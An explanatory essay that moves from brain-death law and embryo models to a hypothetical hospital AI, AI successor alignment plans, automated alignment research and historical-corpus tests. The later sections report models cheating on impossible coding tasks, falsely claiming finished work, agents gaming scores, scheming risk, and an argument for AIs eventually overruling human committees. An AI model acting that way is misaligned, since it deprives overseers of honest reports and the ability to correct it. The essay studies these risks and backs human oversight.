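The committee discussed that case in its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams and colleagues, 1968), and gave two reasons for a new criterion. Patients with permanent brain damage burdened their families and hospitals and occupied beds that others needed. The old criteria could also cause "controversy in obtaining organs for transplantation".

Under the new criterion, a patient was dead if she didn't respond even to intense pain, had no reflexes, and made no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat brain-wave recording helped confirm this, and doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee excluded patients whose body temperature was below 90°F or who had taken drugs such as barbiturates, since their test results couldn't establish that the damage was permanent.

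The committee wanted doctors to declare the patient dead before switching off the ventilator. Otherwise, they would be switching off the ventilator of someone the law still considered alive. The patient's body would be in the same condition either way, so the order mattered only for the doctors' legal protection. The committee also wanted the doctors who declared death to have no part in any later transplant.

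At almost the same time, the World Medical Association met in Sydney. Time reported that the delegates couldn't agree on a precise definition of death but adopted guidelines, very similar to Harvard's, for deciding when a patient is dead.

### Whether the criterion served other ends

Some critics call brain death a legal fiction that exists to permit organ donation. They can point to the committee's own reasons, and to the fact that one of its members, Joseph Murray, had performed the first successful kidney transplant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who took a heart from a hopelessly unconscious patient in the 1960s risked breaking the laws against homicide, and declaring the patient dead removed that risk.

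The committee's motives don't show that its criterion is wrong. De Georgia's *History of brain death as death* suggests that some of the controversy may come from a misunderstanding of how the idea arose. A better criticism is that the committee used the single word "death" to settle two practical questions, when doctors may stop treatment and when they may take organs. Doctors now routinely withdraw ventilators from living patients with the family's agreement, so the first question didn't require a new definition of death. The second question did, because of the *dead donor rule*, which allows surgeons to take vital organs only from the dead.

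The main biological defense of the brain-death criterion is that the brain integrates the body, so that without it only a collection of organs remains. But the neurologist Alan Shewmon has pointed out that brain-dead bodies on ventilators can heal wounds and fight infections, and that a few have carried a pregnancy. Defenders reply that these functions don't integrate the body in the relevant sense. Both sides accept most of the facts, so the dispute over what "death" means has become a dispute over what "integrate" means.

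### "All functions of the entire brain"

The US Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1980, defines death as either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". All fifty states have adopted some form of it.

The standard bedside tests check whether the patient responds, has brainstem reflexes and tries to breathe, but they don't check all functions of the brain. Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, reports that in up to half of the patients who meet the test criteria, the hypothalamus still releases enough of a hormone to regulate the body's water. These patients are dead according to the tests but not according to the plain words of the law.

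The presidential commission that helped write the law had distinguished brain *functions*, which a doctor can observe in an examination, from *activity* in groups of cells. Some doctors classify the hormone release as activity. This is hard to accept, because the hormone serves the whole body, and Bernat, who supports the brain-death standard, calls its release a preserved function. Britain avoided most of the problem by basing its standard on the brainstem, which the same tests examine.

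In 2021, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began work on a revision. The commission could have required scans showing that no blood reached the brain, but this would have reduced the number of donors, and many neurologists think the diagnosis should rest on a bedside examination. A 2023 draft included an option to fit the law to the tests by requiring permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes. Two Catholic bodies, NCBC and USCCB (2023), objected that this would replace whole brain death with "partial brain death".

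NYU Langone Health (2023) describes a survey of comments from 41 organizations, 34 of which favored revision, but groups disagreed about what to change. Medical groups wanted the law to match their tests, patient advocates wanted it to require the family's consent before doctors switched off a ventilator, and some religious groups rejected the brain criterion. The commission suspended the project in late September 2023. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, the drafting committee's leaders wrote that they still hoped "mid-level principles will become apparent".

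The American Academy of Neurology's 2023 guideline already allows doctors to declare brain death even if the hormone function persists. Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025), in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, argue that this conflicts with state law, and they would keep the law and improve the tests. They also relay a good objection to the tests' reputation for accuracy, which is that doctors usually withdraw support after declaring death, so a patient who might have shown signs of recovery never gets the chance. The academy acknowledged two false positives in 2023.

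### "Irreversible" and "permanent"

The same guideline replaced "irreversible", meaning that nobody can restart a function that has stopped, with "permanent", meaning that the function won't restart on its own and nobody will try to restart it.

The difference matters for donors whose hearts stop after doctors withdraw life support. Surgeons usually wait five minutes to make sure the heart won't restart by itself, and then remove the organs. Bernat accepts that circulation has by then stopped permanently but not irreversibly, because resuscitation might still work. Alexander Capron, who directed the presidential commission's staff, told him that they had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". The law's drafters therefore missed an ambiguity that later affected whether some donors are legally dead.

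*Death's Troubled Relationship With the Law* (Parent and Turi, 2020) argues that the law should say "permanent" rather than "irreversible". Doctors have always declared death this way for patients who refused resuscitation, and proving irreversibility would mean trying to revive everyone. To answer the charge that this "gerrymanders" death to obtain organs, Parent and Turi would require doctors to withhold resuscitation only when it couldn't restore any meaningful quality of life. But they acknowledge that the reasoning could become circular, with doctors saying that treatment won't help because the patient is dead, and that the patient is dead because treatment won't help.

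Critics also object that a rescuer's intentions are not a fact about the patient. Suppose two people's hearts stopped five minutes ago and they are in the same physical condition, but only one has refused resuscitation. By the permanence test, the one who refused is dead and the other needs emergency treatment. The test is a sensible guide to what the doctors should do next, but it is strange to describe two patients in the same physical condition so differently.

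*Normothermic regional perfusion* makes the dispute harder to ignore. After a donor is declared dead because her circulation has stopped, surgeons block the vessels to her brain and use a pump to restart circulation in the rest of her body, which keeps the organs healthier. The American College of Physicians (2021) called for a pause in its use. The college argued that the finding of irreversibility was "apparently inaccurate since circulation is restored", according to Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024). Capron himself co-wrote a 2022 article, cited by the US transplant network in OPTN (2023), whose title states that the procedure and American legal standards "are not aligned".

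Defenders can reply that only circulation to the brain matters. On the brain-based view common in Britain, a stopped heart indicates death because it starves the brainstem, so pumping blood to the kidneys doesn't revive the donor. This view is consistent, but it means the donor stays dead partly because surgeons block the vessels to the brain. Still, about 12 Americans die each day for lack of an organ, and Turan (2025) argues in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion* that the procedure is morally required wherever it is feasible.

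According to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), a transplant surgeon reported seeing signs of life in some donors after blood reached their brains. On November 6, 2026, the transplant network approved the first national policy on the procedure. It calls for surgeons to cut the vessels as well as clamp them, so that leaking blood drains away, and recommends against paralyzing drugs, which could hide movement. An earlier letter from the network's president, HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, advised teams to return a donor to her own doctors at once if she showed signs of life. These precautions are useful against error, but they don't settle whether a donor whose blood is circulating again is dead, and one bioethicist told NPR that the policy put "the cart before the horse".

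### Embryos without fertilization

The features that identify an embryo no longer always occur together, too. Until recently, every human embryo came from an egg, had a certain structure and could, with luck, become a baby. Researchers can now grow *stem cell-based embryo models*, three-dimensional structures that reproduce key features of early development without an egg or sperm.

The main rule for ordinary embryos is an age limit. In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization, and Parliament made this the law in 1990. At about that age, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo normally can't split into twins. People who disagreed deeply about what an embryo is could still accept the limit, partly because no laboratory could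 then keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016, two teams grew embryos to within a day or two of the limit.

The rule is hard to apply to the models because they have no fertilization to count as day zero. A model may also start at a stage that an ordinary embryo takes several days to reach, so its age in the dish is a poor measure of its development.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, tried a different dividing line in 2021. It required specialized review for "integrated" models, which represent the whole embryo including its supporting tissues, but not for "non-integrated" ones, which represent only part. The same guidelines also stopped prohibiting the growth of ordinary embryos past 14 days, though they couldn't change national laws.

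The society dropped both terms after four years. Its 2025 update called for all three-dimensional models to have oversight, a scientific rationale and a defined endpoint (ISSCR, 2025). It kept the ban on transferring a model to a uterus and also banned *ectogenesis*, which here means growing a model in an artificial system to the point where it might survive.

Australia and the UK regulate embryo models differently. Australian law counts as an embryo anything that begins organized human development, by whatever process, and has the potential to reach the primitive streak stage. In 2021, the national licensing committee decided that this definition covered models a Monash University team had grown from reprogrammed skin cells, so researchers needed a license to make them. British law defines an embryo circularly, as a live human embryo, and regulators have generally treated the models as falling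 outside that definition. A voluntary code of practice covers them instead. When the 2025 guidelines appeared, the code's supporters were still looking for money to set up its oversight committee, according to the Progress Educational Trust, which co-published the code.

### Comparing the methods

The Harvard committee stipulated a new criterion, which gave doctors an answer within months and made a great many transplants possible. But the committee presented it as a criterion for death itself, rather than as permission to stop treatment or take organs, so each later discovery about hormones or pumps has reopened the question of whether the patients were really dead. Families also dispute the criterion. In 2013, doctors in California used it to declare a girl, Jahi McMath, dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows religious exemptions from the brain criterion, and doctors there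 declared her dead in 2018, when her heart and breathing failed.

Some philosophers would split the concept of death and draw separate lines for organ donation, life insurance and ending treatment. The law already treats adulthood this way, with different ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol. The usual objection is that people would have to say awkward things like "Grandmother is partly dead", though separate legal ages haven't led people to call teenagers partly adult. A stronger objection is that inheritance, marriage and custody of the body all change at death, and with separate lines a family could face years in which some of these had changed and others hadn't.

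Australia's law defines an embryo by its capacity to develop instead of its origin, so it could cover models that its drafters had probably never imagined. But a model's capacity is hard to determine. The conclusive test of whether a human model could become a baby is to try to grow it into one, which the guidelines forbid, so regulators have to rely on animal experiments and on how closely the model resembles an embryo.

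A provisional limit such as 14 days requires the least agreement about the underlying concept, but it works only while there is something to measure, and somebody has to review it. The stem cell society produced its targeted update after about a year of deliberation, while the Uniform Law Commission spent more than two years on the definition of death without agreeing on a text. The society had an easier task because its guidelines don't need the approval of fifty state legislatures, but without that approval it can't force anyone to obey them.

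### What the precedents imply for the ward

For the suspended patients, the existing tests of death conflict:

| Test | Patient on a ventilator with no brain function | Donor five minutes after her heart stops | Suspended patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breath or heartbeat | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Lost functions cannot restart | Dead | Not yet dead | Alive if a restart would work |
| Lost functions will not restart | Dead | Dead | Alive if a restart would work and doctors plan one |

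Medicine stopped using the first test as its only standard because machines had made it unreliable, which is a good reason not to use it on the ward. The other two tests both protect a patient whose scheduled restart will succeed. But if one restart in ten fails, about four of the forty patients are already dead under the second test, and nobody can tell which ones until doctors try to wake them.

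The third test has a worse problem, because the hospital could make a patient count as dead by canceling her restart, then give her kidney to the man two floors down. The Harvard committee tried to prevent this kind of conflict by keeping transplant doctors out of the declaration of death, and the American College of Physicians still wants the two roles kept separate, according to its *New ACP Paper Provides Ethical Guidance Amid Controversies and Changing Practices*. In the hypothetical hospital, one AI system manages both the ward of suspended patients and the search for a kidney, so it shouldn't decide whether a restart goes ahead.

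## Leaving the hard cases to aligned AI successors

The Supreme Court took 39 years to extend the concept of a search to wiretaps, and doctors still disagree about what counts as death. If AI systems create gaps in human concepts faster than people can fill them, the hospital's ethics committee will fall further behind. One proposal is to leave the hardest questions to *successors*, later AI systems that earlier ones help to build, train or check. Developers would first align a system about as capable as the best human experts, so that people could still judge its work. That system would then work out how more capable ones should behave, including in situations that people have no concepts for.

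### Why start at human level

Jan Leike, who now leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, described such a system in 2022 as a "minimum viable product" for alignment, the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Joe Carlsmith, another Anthropic researcher, set out the case in detail in an April 2025 essay. Building a safe system at this level can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could do the same job. It may well be much easier, and many fast copies of the system could then help with the rest. Carlsmith points out that people expect AI systems to take over more and more of the work of building a superintelligence, and safety research won't keep up if it still depends on a few slow humans.

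According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than people. He thinks it is "much easier" to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. He concedes that the field is still working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman.

How well people can judge the work depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith distinguishes improving a numerical score, experimental science and conceptual research. A bad idea in experimental science usually leads to a prediction that fails, but in conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. He would therefore automate the experimental work first, then use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work, for example by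 running many tests of whether AI debates help people judge an answer.

Deciding how "living" should extend to a suspended patient is conceptual research. No experiment on the ward could show that the answer was wrong, so a system might do excellent experimental work for years without anyone learning whether to trust it on this question. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build the first human-level system without major conceptual advances. Even if he is right, they would still need a way to check the system's answers about the ward.

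### How the handover might work

Developers could hand the hard cases to an AI system in three ways. They could give it the whole job, ask it only to build a slightly more capable successor that then builds the next, or ask its advice on whether to trust it with either task. In the hospital, the system might write rules for every future gap, train a better system and leave later gaps to that one, or advise the directors on whether to let it do either. The weakness of using it as an adviser is that a system with poor judgment about suspension may also be wrong about how good its judgment is.

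The usual standard for handing over is that the system should be more capable and more trustworthy than the people it replaces, but it doesn't have to be perfect. That is reasonable for research, because human researchers make mistakes too. It fits the ward less well, because the committee's authority to interpret the hospital's instruction doesn't depend on being better at philosophy than the system.

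In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes how a chain of small handovers could work. AI systems would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside dangers, and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt would begin with systems barely capable enough for this, because more capable ones are harder to check and more likely to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing their own goals.

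The first systems could have imperfect judgment as long as they were good enough to make each successor better aligned, wiser and more competent. They would then be in what Greenblatt calls a "Basin of Good Deference", where they would recover from small errors. They would remain open to correction by some group of people, pass that disposition on to their successors, and clarify unclear cases as they arose. People would still make the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

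Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he is not confident about how hard it is to reach. He guesses that with a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. This estimate assumes that the first systems aren't scheming. He also says that handing over in a rush would be very risky and more time would be far better.

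The plan requires concept extrapolation from the beginning. To stay open to correction by the ethics committee, a successor has to know whether suspended members still have a vote. Redwood Research expects successors to refine such cases "in a reasonable way as needed", but a gap leaves open what counts as reasonable.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how much of this work AI agents can already do. In this Anthropic study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten well-known failures out of small open models. The failures included flattery, deception, invented facts and social bias. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, repeating these steps:

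1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks. It rejects the model if its general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions has clearly become worse.

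The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, they also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. The improvement didn't generalize when agents trained against only one benchmark instead of a varied set.

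For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human ideas, according to Anthropic's summary. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

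They also tried something closer to the successor proposal by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker system can help align a stronger one, at least for problems people have already identified and can measure.

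The check for side effects was fairly loose. With the best methods, instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These drops passed the check because it used so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A system that is supposed to defer to people must not get much worse at following instructions.

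The study has little bearing on questions without measurable answers. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could test fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment, and they caution that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. To use the same method on the ward, somebody would first have to write down how the system should treat suspended patients, which the committee hasn't decided.

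The method could still help a model recognize open questions. One of the ten failures was concealing uncertainty, and its benchmarks included AbstentionBench, the collection of questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. The agents closed 39% of the gap on that benchmark. Similar agents might train the hospital system to admit more often that a question is open, even though they couldn't answer it.

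### Errors that reviewers don't notice

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no system is scheming. It concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A system that learns from human judgments of such work will pick up the flaws, and reviewers with the same flaws won't notice them.

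Such tasks include judging what a test result implies about a system's behavior after release and combining many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten reports conclude that a successor will leave suspended patients alone until the committee rules. The directors start with even odds, and each report is twice as likely to reach this conclusion when it is true as when it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the conclusion is wrong is about 0.1%.

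But suppose all ten reports assume that the successor behaves the same way in tests as on the ward. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case the reports show nothing, the chance of error is:

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.051$$

The risk is now about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, although no individual report needs to contain a mistake in its experiments or calculations.

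In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an aether until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the error. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with Reed (2026) that developers notice and try again when an attempt to make a more capable model fails, but that a serious alignment failure may be irreversible.

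Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. The first is that training for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. On the ward, if committee members never think about the years that patients lose with their children, a system trained on their approval has no incentive to mention them.

AI systems may also rely on arguments that people can't follow. This is a serious problem when people lack a relevant concept, since the best argument for waking patients every year may depend on an idea nobody on the committee has. The chess grandmasters' progress suggests that people can learn some machine concepts, but the researchers had discarded the ones that were too hard to teach.

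A third problem is that copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the Anthropic study, 98% of the proposed methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. If a hundred copies agree that a suspended patient is dead, their agreement is little more evidence than one copy's opinion. Every copy could also accept a persuasive but mistaken philosophical argument that someone in a mixed group of people might object to.

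The other two reasons are weaker here. One is that AI systems make mistakes people wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. But a strange extension of "living" would often have strange consequences, and if the system listed them, the committee could reject the extension. The other is that AI systems can produce more research than people have time to check. That would overwhelm the committee if every patient needed a separate ruling, but all forty suspended patients raise much the same question.

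Current models already make the more obvious kinds of errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of two models, since replaced by newer ones, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of them. In the Anthropic study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and most of these agents had simply resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. People can recognize these tricks when they see them, but they may not recognize a wrong answer about suspension even after reading all the reasoning behind it.

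Carlsmith has two good replies. First, reviewers initially only have to judge work at the level of top experts, not superhuman work. Second, companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, because they want AI systems to design products and cure diseases, which also requires judging work without clear criteria. He accepts that conceptual alignment research may still be harder to judge than this other work.

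Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train systems on easier tasks and rely on good judgment carrying over to harder ones. They could also use *scalable oversight*, which helps people supervise more capable systems, usually by breaking a task into parts. The paper also suggests having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check.

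Irving is skeptical that good behavior will carry over to new situations. He told Reed about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote horribly racist poems. These poems were only an unfamiliar instance of a concept the team already had, since everyone on it could recognize the racism. Scalable oversight has the same limit as iterated amplification, because if the committee has no view on a question, breaking it up only produces smaller questions on which the committee also has no view.

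### The judgment after twenty generations

Suppose each generation of systems passes on the intended judgment about gaps with a probability of 0.98. If later systems never recover a judgment that an earlier one lost, the chance that it survives twenty generations is:

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Even a 2% risk of failure at each handover adds up to a one-in-three chance of failure over twenty handovers. Transformer compares the process to a game of telephone, in which "check your work carefully" could turn into "make your work look carefully checked".

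The "Basin of Good Deference" depends on later systems repairing earlier mistakes. Suppose each new generation has a 20% chance of noticing and repairing a lost judgment. The chance that the latest generation has the intended judgment then levels off at:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.02} \approx 0.91$$

It stays there no matter how many generations follow. But suppose half of the errors come from something all the systems share, such as their training data, so no generation ever detects them. Shared and unshared errors arise independently, each with a 1% chance per generation, and the systems repair only the unshared ones.

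| | After 20 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 67% | 13% |
| Every error repairable | 91% | 91% |
| Half of errors shared and never repaired | 78% | 35% |

If the reviewers share errors, the judgment again decays, but more slowly. Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. It can also create new problems, since Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

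The percentages are invented, and a real judgment could be partly right. Even in the optimistic case, where each generation has a 20% chance of repairing an error, the error lasts five generations on average, and surgeons could take many kidneys in that time.

Repair also requires a standard to compare with, such as the committee's ruling and recorded reasons, so that a later system can detect that its predecessor departed from them. If the committee never ruled, there is no intended judgment to preserve, and the systems' answers could drift without any system making an identifiable mistake. Each generation can still preserve the information that the question is open and that the committee has the authority to settle it.

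### Who should decide questions of value

Even AI successors that perfectly preserved every human judgment would face cases that require new judgments. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. The post favors systems that think carefully about moral arguments and change their values in response.

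The essay's best argument is that people have a long record of moral error. Almost every past society accepted cruelty or discrimination that now seems indefensible, and ours probably makes similar mistakes. A system that preserved present values would preserve those mistakes too. Copying the people around it is not always the best way for a system to extend a principle. A system that did so in 1776 would have omitted votes for women. The essay also predicts that AI systems will become wiser and more virtuous than people, and will make decisions fast enough to keep up with new technology.

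Bentham's Bulldog would not hand decisions over to AI systems yet. They would first need to show that they aren't scheming, are very good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and remain willing to revise their values for good reasons. They would also need a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. They would take over most decisions only once they were vastly more intelligent than people.

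One objection is that this would deprive people of a say in their own future. The essay replies that most future minds may be digital, and that human control could exclude them far more seriously. It also offers a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. This would protect many ordinary human interests, but dividing territory wouldn't help in the ward, because the people and the disputed question are in the same place.

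Redwood Research's plan instead keeps long-run decisions about values with people, even after AI systems have taken over most other work. This preserves the option of handing those decisions over later. Taking control back could be difficult, partly because people who only review an AI system's proposals may lose the ability to make such decisions themselves. Bentham's Bulldog worries that trying to prevent a handover now could mean it never happens. That would be a real loss if the systems would decide better, but people can keep control and still revise their values, as the Supreme Court did when it abandoned its test from *Olmstead*.

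The argument for leaving hard cases to AI successors depends on whether people can recognize moral judgment better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers and designing philosophy benchmarks, which could show that a system understands existing arguments. These tests would be much less informative when the system reached a conclusion that most philosophers rejected, because they would have to decide whether it had found a moral truth or made a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog says the system could then tell people whether objective moral truths exist, but this assumes that people have already established its philosophical ability. Until someone has a better test, the stronger case is for leaving the final decision with people and letting AI systems argue for changing it.

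Suppose the committee hears a full explanation and decides to protect suspended patients who would wake up without their memories, while the hospital's AI system concludes that those patients are dead. Under Redwood Research's plan, the committee's ruling stands. Bentham's Bulldog might eventually let a proven system overrule the committee, but the hospital's system doesn't meet the essay's conditions. For now, both views support following the committee.

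### What successors can and can't take over

The hospital can postpone some questions. It doesn't need a complete theory of death or a rule for every possible kind of suspension. A later system may find a useful distinction that nobody has thought of, or improve the restart procedure so much that some of the disagreement no longer matters.

But even if the first system's only job is to train a successor, it already has to notice gaps, act sensibly while they are open and defer to the people entitled to settle them. Suppose it assembles training examples from the hospital's records, which label everyone without a pulse or brain activity as dead. If it gives suspended patients the same label, the successor will learn to classify them as dead, although nobody decided that. To avoid this, the first system has to notice that the old label may not fit, mark the cases as open and ask the committee.

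In the meantime, the first system has to keep the suspension equipment running, because no successor could bring back patients who died waiting for a better answer. If the directors refuse to release the successor, it also has to accept their decision, even if it is confident the successor is ready. These requirements have gaps too, such as what "keep the patients safe" means if another year of suspension would separate them from their families. The first system can't leave those cases to the successor, because the successor doesn't exist yet.

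Some rulings can't wait for a successor. The man who needs a kidney may die within weeks, and doctors plan to wake the patients on set dates. In these cases, the committee has to make at least a provisional ruling based on what it understands now. For questions that can wait, the first system should keep the original charts, the committee's reasons and a list of what remains undecided, so that a successor can reconsider them without relying on the first system's summary.

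## Testing extrapolation when there is no agreed answer

Before the hospital's directors rely on the first system, or let it train a successor, they will want to test how it handles gaps. An ordinary test needs a list of correct answers, which nobody has for the suspended patients. If the directors wrote one, they would close the gap, and the test would show only whether the system had learned their decision. Testers therefore have to use cases where people have an answer that the system has never seen, or grade something other than the answer.

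### Withholding a concept

Developers could remove every mention of adoption from a system's training data. The system would then learn that a child's mother both gave birth to her and raises her. Testers could describe an adopted child, ask the system who her mother is, and compare its answer with people's answers.

Researchers have done something similar with grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes *filtered corpus training*, in which they delete every sentence containing some construction, train a model on the rest, and compare it with an identical model trained on everything. In one case, they deleted all sentences with subjects like "the keys to the cabinet". If the filtered model judges sentences with the deleted construction almost as well as the model trained on everything, it has probably learned the rule from the remaining text. *A Unified Assessment of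 the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removed only 0.067% of sentences to hide direct evidence of how words like "herself" refer back to a noun.

The text that remains after filtering still contains hints. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence, such as an example of the construction itself, from indirect evidence, which requires the learner to make an inference. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), models that had never seen phrases like "a beautiful five days" still generalized to them by learning from related constructions. But when other researchers inserted made-up words into the training data, models learned from direct examples and not from indirect ones. The earlier models may therefore have succeeded partly because the filters missed some evidence.

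Adoption would be much harder to filter out than a construction, because deleting the word would leave in the stories of Moses, Oedipus and Cinderella's stepmother. Developers could instead try to make a trained model forget the concept. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes this for scientific results. The model unlearns a theorem and whatever leads to it, then tries to derive it again, and a program checks the proof. However, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) expresses doubt that forgetting is easy when the content is "not a single fact but a whole social context", a description that also fits family life.

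People also disagree, so testers should compare the system with the spread of human answers. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) used a suitable design, tuning a model on people's responses to 92 of 112 rules and then comparing it with people on the other 20. A system that passed such a test about adoption would probably share people's habits of generalizing. That would be weaker evidence about "alive", because people find several ways of extending that word natural.

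### ProgressGym

Testers can also use a real historical change by giving a model only texts from before it. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of tests built on roughly this idea. The researchers collected 38 GB of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, and further trained copies of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's texts. They made a small and a large model for each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of the time. They then summarized each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews.

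An AI system then learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in, in chronological order. In PG-Follow, it has to match the values of the current century. In PG-Predict, it scores more for matching later centuries, whose preferences it hasn't yet seen. In PG-Coevolve, the system's answers also influence the stand-in, and the score depends on how closely the stand-in comes to resemble later centuries.

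Qiu and colleagues compared an algorithm that simply realigned the system to each new century with two that forecast where preferences were heading. If people preferred answer A in one century (−1) and answer B in the next (+1), for example, a straight-line forecast for the century after is a stronger preference for B (+3). These are the best scores with one common training method, direct preference optimization:

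| Task | Keeping up | Simpler forecast | More elaborate forecast | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 | 8 |
| PG-Predict | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 | 45 |
| PG-Coevolve | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 | 45 |

Keeping up did slightly better than forecasting, even on the prediction task. With a different training method, the elaborate forecast scored higher on that task, 29.5 to 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. The stand-ins also gave similar answers to basic moral questions in every century, so a system could score fairly well on those questions without learning any trend.

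A high score would show little about the ability to extend concepts. The forecasts strengthen or weaken a preference between two given answers, so they can't produce a third. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that new concepts seem to drive much moral progress and that their approach has no clear way to handle them. They also removed questions that depended on a particular time, including any about relatively new things. That was sensible for comparing nine centuries, but it excludes questions like whether a wiretap is a search, where a new technology opened an old concept to conflicting interpretations.

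### Models trained only on old texts

Llama 3 had also been trained on modern text before it was trained on thirteenth-century text, so the stand-ins may have retained information about later history. Later projects train models from scratch on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) uses 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) trains TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese, so testers could eventually check whether a result depends on one culture's texts.

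TypewriterLM's texts end 15 years before the US Supreme Court first ruled on wiretaps. Testers could describe a wiretap to the model and ask whether it counts as a search. Talkie would be a poor choice because its texts include case law through 1930 and may contain the ruling.

Even careful filtering lets some later text through, often because a modern editor added an introduction or a library recorded the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could name the president in 1936, and the current version can still give some information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had picked up information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because the catalogue dated a long-running series by its first volume. That leak could ruin a test of how a model with a 1913 cutoff would extend the idea of equality.

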